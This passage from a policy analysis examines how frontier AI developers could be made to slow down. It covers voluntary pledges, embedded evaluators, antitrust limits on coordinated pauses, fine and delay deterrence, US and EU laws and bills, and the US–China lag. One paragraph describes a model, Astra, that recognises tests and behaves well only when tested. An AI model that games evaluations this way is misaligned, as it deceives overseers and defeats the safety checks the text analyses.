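Anthropic's own policy probably did not require it to slow down alone, because rivals were a few months behind and it could hardly claim clear evidence that none would catch up soon. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's September essay did not commit the company to this either. Eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic temporarily slowed down on its own anyway.

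There are still reasons to doubt how much this shows. The delay was partly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, which would hurt Anthropic first. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, which made its reputation for caution more valuable. But if its lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it, and a firm that cared only about winning the race would be unlikely to risk that. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic extended the delay past January after a rival had released a better model.

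Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Common Dreams). Unlike Anthropic's policy, this promise has no exception for what rivals do. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. The promise is also nearly impossible to enforce, because only the company's leaders know what they believe.

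Repeated dealings and reputation have led developers to show some restraint, but only for weeks and mostly after something went wrong. Developers have not shown that they would hold back for as long as safety work needed while a rival kept going. The third condition, that voluntary promises don't solve the problem, looks likely but unproven, because developers have not yet faced that test.

### Promises made together

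Employees were among the first to ask for joint action in 2026. OpenAI researchers were among the signers of a July petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The petition put pressure on the companies but didn't bind them to anything. Its signers have some power because they are hard to replace and know what happens inside the laboratories.

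The most concrete joint step is embedding evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes to make safety something companies compete on. According to Infobae, the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without the company's editorial control, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access was permanent.

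The idea spread quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, while Musk praised the practice without promising to adopt it. Musk's company, xAI, had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. The two responses differ about as one would expect if reputation matters more to some developers than to others.

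Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to carry out the plan, and that outsiders evaluated its latest model before release. But thezvi, who praised both companies' promises, writes that those promises have not fully survived "contact with reality". The laboratories have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. This may be reasonable, but it weakens the scheme, because a company hiding a breach would hide it where evaluators can't look.

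Even with full access, evaluators can only check a company's conduct against the rules it has to follow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. If a company's policy allows it to race whenever its lead disappears, evaluators may correctly report that it is following its policy while it races. They could still shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, if rivals learned of their findings quickly.

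The White House accord of 29 September also relies on audits, but a company could fail one or withdraw from the accord without breaking any law. The major laboratories already test their models before release, with help from outsiders, but thezvi doubts that bad results would have consequences.

| Promise | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Staff and outside reviewers, in part | Criticism, or a revised policy |
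| OpenAI's competitor clause | Anyone, if OpenAI announces the change | Criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within the access they get | A published report |
| White House accord | Auditors | No legal penalty |

Any of these cases could lead to resignations, lost customers or an angry regulator, which might hurt a company that depends on its reputation. But nobody has promised to impose these penalties, so a company considering breaking its word can only guess at the consequences.

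Developers could instead agree in advance to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of such a scheme. In the weakest, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests several developers' models, and those developers all pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

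If developers agreed that all of them would stop when any one failed a safety test, a company would have much less reason to hide a dangerous result, because reporting it would not put the company behind its competitors. The agreement would also give a trailing developer a reason to hope that the leader fails, since the pause might give it time to copy what the leader had already released. The companies' actions in 2026 resembled the weakest version, with some early outside testing but no agreement that one company's failure would stop the others.

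### What antitrust law allows

Part of the reason is US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint promise to delay new models could easily count as one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information as concerns. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can recover three times their loss.

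A good motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

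Adding a penalty makes a private agreement more effective but legally riskier. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, and their guild could fine members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild, objecting among other things to its private system for judging and punishing violations. If AI developers fined each other for releasing models too early, they would invite the same objection. A court might also refuse to enforce the fines, so compliance would again depend on goodwill.

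Neither case involved a risk of catastrophe, and a court might be more lenient towards a narrow agreement on testing. Developers already cooperate in less restrictive ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, share safety information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, though Felstead notes that few details of the arrangement are public. Separate pledges by each company, such as the one on embedded evaluators, are also legally safer than a contract between companies. In September, Amodei went further by proposing common limits on the pace of progress, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging".

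Legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation even where the law would allow it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines whether developers could carry out the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised, and warns that antitrust law might prevent it. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024.

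Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption, while OpenAI says the companies don't need one. These positions conflict less if they concern different agreements. Companies can probably share test methods or incident reports without an exemption, but a contract to hold back products, with fines for early release, would be much harder to defend without one.

An exemption would also have to guard against companies using safety as an excuse to raise prices. It could require them to publish their agreement and get a regulator's approval for any joint delay. Even then, the exemption would only permit a binding contract, so a developer that expected to gain most from racing could refuse to sign.

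## What a mandate must do to be binding

A law would bind even a developer that refused to sign an agreement, as long as breaking the law left it worse off than obeying. The fourth condition is that a mandate can achieve this. That depends on what the law requires, who checks compliance, and what happens to a developer caught breaking it.

### The laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest fines of the laws now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand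 documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply, but the Act still binds it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

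New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law, SB 315.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its own framework, but the developer decides how strict that framework is. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause much as it did. The legislators behind the three state laws don't claim the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the laboratories to negotiate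 a pacing agreement immediately, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### How large a fine would have to be

The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of a year's revenue, or only about 11 days' worth. To see what it could deter, suppose a law imposed that fine for breaking the 60-day version of the wait that Amodei has proposed. The wait would delay work on the next model, not the release of the current one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the responsible agency could extend it.

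A developer that skipped the wait might finish its next model 60 days early. If this raised its revenue by a share x while it was ahead, it would gain 60x days of revenue. A certain fine of 11 days' revenue would deter it only if

60x < 11

which means that x has to be below about 18 per cent. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, the expected fine is 5.5 days of revenue and x has to be below about 9 per cent.

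These figures treat all the extra revenue as profit. If serving the extra customers costs half of it, both cutoffs double. But two other things make the fine a weaker deterrent. First, the EU calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than 4 days of current revenue, and even a fine that is sure to be imposed deters only if x is below 6 per cent. Second, the lead may last. If the developer obeys the rule from then on but still finishes each of its next five models 60 days early, it is ahead for 300 days in total, and the cutoff falls below 4 per cent.

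American penalties are mostly fixed sums. The table compares them for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue and a breach that lasts 60 days. It includes two bills that Congress has not passed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. None of these laws or bills includes Amodei's wait, so the table compares only the size of the fines.

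| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Rise in revenue that a certain fine would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.04% |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $60 million | 0.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $120 million | 1.5% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $1.2 billion | 15% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 18% |

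A developer of this size earns $1 million in about ten minutes. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU's maximum. A fixed fine is much harsher for a small developer. For one that earns $500 million a year, a fine of $1 million a day takes almost three quarters of its revenue. Fines tied to revenue, which Anthropic's June framework proposed, avoid this problem.

Lawsuits could add to these amounts. If an AI model attacks someone's systems, the victim has a good reason to find out who was responsible, so liability relies less on inspectors. But liability does little to deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages would be many times what it could pay.

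### Holding back the model

A regulator could instead hold back the developer's next model. Suppose a developer skips the 60-day wait, and the regulator catches it with probability q and delays its next model by T days. On average, the developer then ends up

60 − q × T

days ahead of where it would have been. If the regulator catches every breach, a delay of 60 days cancels the advantage. If it catches half, the delay has to be 120 days, so that a developer that gets caught ends up 60 days behind.

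When the penalty for cheating is a delay, the regulator doesn't need to know what a lead is worth, as long as being a day behind hurts the developer about as much as being a day ahead helps it. A more valuable lead makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the delay a harsher penalty. This is an advantage over fines, because the value of a lead is so uncertain.

Existing powers to stop a model don't work quite like this. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the EU market. In the US, the Office of Rep. Lieu says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Powers that a government can use only in an emergency would not deter a developer from skipping a routine wait, because one skipped wait is rarely an emergency.

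Withdrawing a model already on the market also hurts customers who have built their businesses on it. A regulator would probably hesitate to do that over a missed test, and developers know it. Delaying a model that nobody uses yet is easier, so it's a more believable threat.

### Breaches that outsiders can't see

If a law requires approval before release, anyone can spot a developer that releases a model without approval. But developers make many of the most important decisions before release. For example, OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

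Amodei's proposed wait would be even harder to police. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the day it begins. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies. Server logs could show that engineers used a new model on the tenth day, but they might not show whether the work made the next model safer or more capable, and often it would do both.

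Other laws can help a little. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This check only applies to companies that sell shares to the public, and only to what they choose to disclose.

People with inside access can see much more. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that researchers from METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators who can measure a company's pace that well might also notice if it skipped a two-month wait. But Anthropic invited METR, and a company with something to hide wouldn't, so a law would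 have to give evaluators a right of access. Such access would also shorten the detection lag, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can be enough to keep both firms pacing.

### Tests that make mistakes

Even with full access, a regulator has to rely on tests that sometimes fail a careful developer or pass a careless one. Both mistakes weaken a fine. In the first prisoner's dilemma, skipping the safety work saved a firm 1. Suppose a regulator now fines every firm whose model fails an official check. Careless firms fail with probability d and careful firms with probability f. Being careful reduces the expected fine by d − f times the fine, so a firm will take care only if

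(d − f) × fine > 1

If careless firms fail half the time, the results are:

| How often careful firms fail | Fine needed | Average fine a careful firm pays | Each firm's profit if both are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | −1 |

When careful firms fail the test more than half as often as careless ones, a fine large enough to make firms careful leaves both earning less than the 2 they each earned with no law. If both kinds of firm fail equally often, no fine gives them a reason to be careful. A developer might therefore sincerely want a common standard and still oppose a law that enforced it with unreliable tests.

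Firms can also comply with a safety standard only in part. *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability* (Chen and Serfes, 2011) models two firms whose quality a regulator measures with some error. The fine is proportional to how far measured quality falls short of the standard. In the model, the lower-quality firm improves but usually stays below the standard, because the last improvements would cost more than they save in fines. The paper cites research finding that a third of California's nursing homes still didn't comply three years after minimum staffing rules took effect.

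Making the standard stricter can then give a careful firm a much stronger reason to improve while barely affecting a careless one. Suppose the standard is 10, the careless firm's quality is 7 and the careful firm's is 10.5, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The careless firm fails almost every time, and the careful firm fails 31 per cent of the time. If the regulator raises the standard to 11, the careless firm's chance of failing hardly changes, but the careful firm's rises to 69 per cent.

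Chen and Serfes find that, once the standard is strict enough, raising it further widens the gap between the firms. Prices rise relative to quality, and fewer people buy. They assume customers can see quality perfectly, which isn't true of AI safety, so the price effects may not carry over. The effect on incentives is more general. A stricter but imprecise test for frontier models could mostly lead developers that were already careful to do extra work.

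AI tests can pass unsafe models and fail safe ones. A model like Astra, which could often recognise a test, might pass by behaving well only when it's being tested. A careful developer could also fail because its model answered questions that merely resembled dangerous ones. Repeating a test reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the model recognises the test every time.

### Evaluators that developers choose

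A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can avoid the strict ones, and evaluators know this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested the effect of a similar arrangement on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

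These results give a good reason to have a regulator assign the evaluators for AI models and pay them from a levy on developers. But the same reform might achieve less for AI, because a judgement about whether a model might escape its developer's control is much harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. Governments would also have to find enough evaluators.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, was the most detailed attempt at a federal system when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It has three tiers:

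| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Lighter than for larger developers |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
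| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also undergo review by a licensed assessor |

The auditor in the middle tier checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer may pay for the audit. The assessor in the top tier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The Commerce Department would license assessors and could revoke an assessor's licence if it approved a developer whose precautions turned out to be inadequate, unless the assessor had pointed out the problem and recommended a fix.

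Assessors would therefore have something to lose from being lenient, but the threat is weak if bad judgements are rarely discovered. If a careless developer had a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that exposed its assessor, the assessor could expect to collect fees for about a century before being exposed. The department would therefore have to check assessors' work without waiting for an accident.

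Precautions count as adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this could allow a model with $200 billion in expected benefits to pass despite a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected damage is only $100 billion. The developer would have good reason to overstate the benefits, and an assessor would find it hard to prove the developer wrong.

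The July bill also lets the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophe is imminent. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the bill otherwise left developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. It also warned that the market for assessors would take years to develop, while the bill would override state laws immediately. Fathom (2026), which promotes licensed private assessors, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems well before an emergency.

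Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The new version would let the government block dangerous models but still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

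### Government review and other bills

Other legislators want the government to examine the models. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required Department of Energy testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with a Republican, Mike Lawler. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first.

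Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through unchecked. President Trump's executive order of 2 June relies on voluntary access and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

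Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the strongest of the current proposals. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

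| Proposal | What would change a developer's incentives | What would mostly inform |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders; fines, for smaller developers | Published frameworks and audits |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Assessors' findings |
| American AI Security Act | No release during the review | Data given to the agency |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block models and limit pace; liability | Findings that evaluators make public |
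| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | A delay, if the regulator can detect breaches and punish them | Reports on internal use |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No direct penalty for continuing | Federal tracking of AI that improves AI |

The licence and the government review have an advantage over larger fines because releasing a model without permission is obvious. A developer could still cheat on the tests or use the model internally first. Amodei's wait covers internal use, but it needs a penalty and inspectors with access.

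Bills that only inform the public can still be useful. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal centre track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. If developers are in an assurance game, reliable information about their rivals might be enough for them to cooperate. But the centre would have to report how fast particular companies were moving, since a company couldn't learn from a general industry report whether a rival was keeping its word.

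### What a badly designed rule would cost

A rule that delays a safe model also delays its benefits. If a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 18 per cent, holding it back for 60 days costs the developer about 11 days of revenue, the same as the EU's maximum fine. Customers lose too, and so do patients if the model would have sped up medical research. A 60-day delay can be worth these losses, but another 60 days spent waiting for an evaluator causes the same losses again and adds no safety.

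Queues for review seem likely. A team that needed 30 days for each model would have taken four months to review Google's four autumn releases, even if no other company had released anything. A regulator could review only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, but someone would have to check that the others weren't. Hiring more evaluators would help, though they would often come from the small group of experts that the laboratories also want to hire.

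Legislation can also become outdated. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress can bring them back in. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act covers an operator only if it earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year. If that description is exact, the most capable model on the market might not be covered when it first goes on sale, because it would have no earnings from the previous year.

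Fathom replies that licensed assessors can keep improving their methods because the FRONTIER Act doesn't write a particular test into law. That is a sensible way to keep tests up to date, as long as assessors don't also compete to be lenient. Legislators also have to choose carefully which companies a rule covers, since Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum safety standard for the firm that adapts a model can make its product less safe.

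Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI systems could increasingly do compliance work, which may make compliance cheaper. They suggest that some rules could take effect only once automation has brought the cost of complying below a set level. This would help smaller developers most.

The savings would be smaller for the obligations that matter most here. AI can draft a report or run thousands of tests overnight, but it can't shorten a 60-day wait. A regulator would also need a reason to trust safety evidence that an AI system had produced about itself or a closely related system. A rule that takes effect only once compliance is cheap might come too late for the models it was meant to control.

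### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The new Congress meets in January, but Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI, remains president.

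A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this is probably achievable. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, again assuming every Democrat voted in favor. Wiblin expects that to be very difficult unless the bill is too weak to be of much use.

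In September, Obernolte hoped to get the FRONTIER Act a committee hearing in November and combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, Congress had passed none of the main frontier safety bills. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revised version, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Lieu wants the House to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

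Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But the September accord that introduced those audits is voluntary.

Even if the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, most of it would take effect only 18 months later. The leading developers could overtake each other several times before then. They would also have a reason to train their riskiest models before the rules began, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

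Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports, stronger security for model weights and perhaps a kill switch. Congress could also put AI provisions or money for the federal centre into a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Whistleblowers and incident reports would make it easier to detect breaches of a common safety standard, but developers would still lack such a standard.

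## Developers that the rule does not reach

The fifth condition is that a mandate covers the rivals that matter. Even if Congress passed a strict law in 2027, it would not control what Chinese laboratories train in China, and several of the bills exempt small developers. But a mandate doesn't have to cover every rival, because if enough firms comply, they can gain even while others stay out.

### The smallest group that gains

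Schelling called this threshold k. It is the smallest number of people who do better by choosing the costly option together than if nobody had chosen it, even though no one else chooses it.

Suppose an industry has six firms. Complying costs a firm 1, and each firm that complies adds 0.5 to the payoff of all six, including its own. If k firms comply, each of them gets 0.5k − 1. Two firms would only break even, so the smallest group that gains is three. Now suppose each firm outside the rule also takes 0.25 from every complier, perhaps by winning customers while the complier is busy testing. Each complier then gets

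0.5k − 1 − 0.25 × (6 − k)

and the smallest group is four:

| Firms complying | Each complier's payoff if outsiders do no harm | Each complier's payoff if each outsider takes 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Firms would leave any of these groups if there were no penalty. If outsiders do no harm, a firm that stops complying saves 1 and loses 0.5. If outsiders do harm, the firm also avoids its losses to them, so it gains 0.5 by leaving a group of six and 1 by leaving a group of four. A law that covers only four of the firms therefore needs an expected penalty twice as large as a law that covers all six.

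Real firms also differ in strength. Five complying firms get 1.5 each before any losses to the sixth firm, so they would be better off with no rule if the sixth takes more than 1.5 from each. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the US and dozens of strong developers in China. One Chinese developer close behind the leaders could matter more than dozens far behind.

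Partial coverage can still make the public safer. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent if only one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction that would come from binding all three labs to the rule.

### How far behind the Chinese laboratories are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the US. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models.

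Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones became less settled in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models while costing 40 per cent less. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the best models at offensive cyber tasks. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, told the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". In late November Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the gap might widen to nine months.

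Differences in test scores make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent in Stanford's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the gap fell from about 15 per cent earlier in the year to 3 per cent in October, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because a model can be two points behind and still need half a year to catch up if progress on the test has slowed.

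Epoch's index is easier to convert into time, because the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap is about seven and a half months, close to the average lag. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, a width equal to nearly a year of progress.

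All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a safety rule made US companies hold back finished models, the measured gap would shrink even if their private lead stayed the same. The overall gap may also be the wrong measure for a safety rule, because a model some months behind can be more dangerous to the public than a better one with working safeguards. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best US models at cyber tasks, but Khanna quotes the joint assessment as finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

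Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate, so the lag depends on how one measures it. Even if a law keeps a dangerous capability out of US products, people may be able to download a model that has it only four to seven months later.

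### How long a lead would last

A six-month lead doesn't necessarily disappear after a six-month pause. A follower moves ahead partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, and as it gets closer there is less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives how long a follower takes to catch a leader that stops completely:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

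where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies four fifths of its progress, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lead. The formula gives these results, in months:

| Lead when the leader stops | No copying | Copying supplies half | Copying supplies four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
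| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 9.7 | 14 |
| 9 | 9 | 12.5 | 18 |

If the US leads by seven months, it could halt development completely for seven to 14 months before Chinese developers caught up. For open-weight models that are four months behind, the range is four to eight months.

Most proposals would slow developers down instead of stopping them. Suppose each generation of models takes US developers six months, and a 60-day wait stretches this to eight. If Chinese developers copy nothing, they gain two months in every generation and close a seven-month lead in 28 months. If copying supplies four fifths of their progress, their own research runs at a fifth of the old US speed. US developers would still move at three quarters of their old speed, so their lead would shrink towards 69 per cent of its original size.

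How much Chinese developers copy therefore matters as much as how far behind they are, but nobody has measured it. Gan infers a figure of 81 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower about six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. The table also assumes steady speeds, so a follower whose computing power is growing would catch up sooner than it shows.

Keeping the lead also doesn't guarantee that a domestic rule makes the world safer. In Gan's simulations with a racing follower, some rules that reduced the danger from the leader's own AI raised the danger worldwide. They slowed the leader late in the race, so the follower could catch up when AI was already very capable, and Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

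### When waiting loses its value

Opponents of restraint argue that any slowdown hands the lead to China. Amodei partly agrees, writing in his September essay that US companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a threshold, the argument could rule out restraint at any lead. A law could specify one, such as a measured lead of six months, above which its waiting periods apply.

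One reply is that an AI disaster would hurt the leading country too, so it has its own reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows when this reply fails. Two countries each decide whether to be the first to deploy an extremely powerful AI system. The first takes the whole prize if the system is safe, and both suffer if it isn't. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe:

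| Cost of a disaster to each country | Expected payoff from going first | Expected payoff from going second |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | −50 | −120 |
| 6,000 | −1,130 | −1,200 |

Going first is better than going second by 70 in both rows. The expected loss from a disaster is the same for both countries, so it doesn't affect this comparison. Both would prefer that nobody deployed the system, which would give each of them 0, but each deploys it to avoid coming second.

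Distrust makes this worse, because the country that most fears a disaster then has the strongest reason to hurry. If a country thinks its rival's system has only a 60 per cent chance of being safe, it loses 240 by going second in the first row, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 190. In the second row, that advantage rises to 1,270.

These results depend on the rival deploying its system anyway. If holding back made the rival hold back too, a country would compare −50 with 0 and wait. The paper contrasts its model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a severe enough disaster makes mutual restraint stable. The risk of a shared disaster therefore gives countries a good reason to make an agreement, but only a weak reason to wait alone once a rival is about to deploy.

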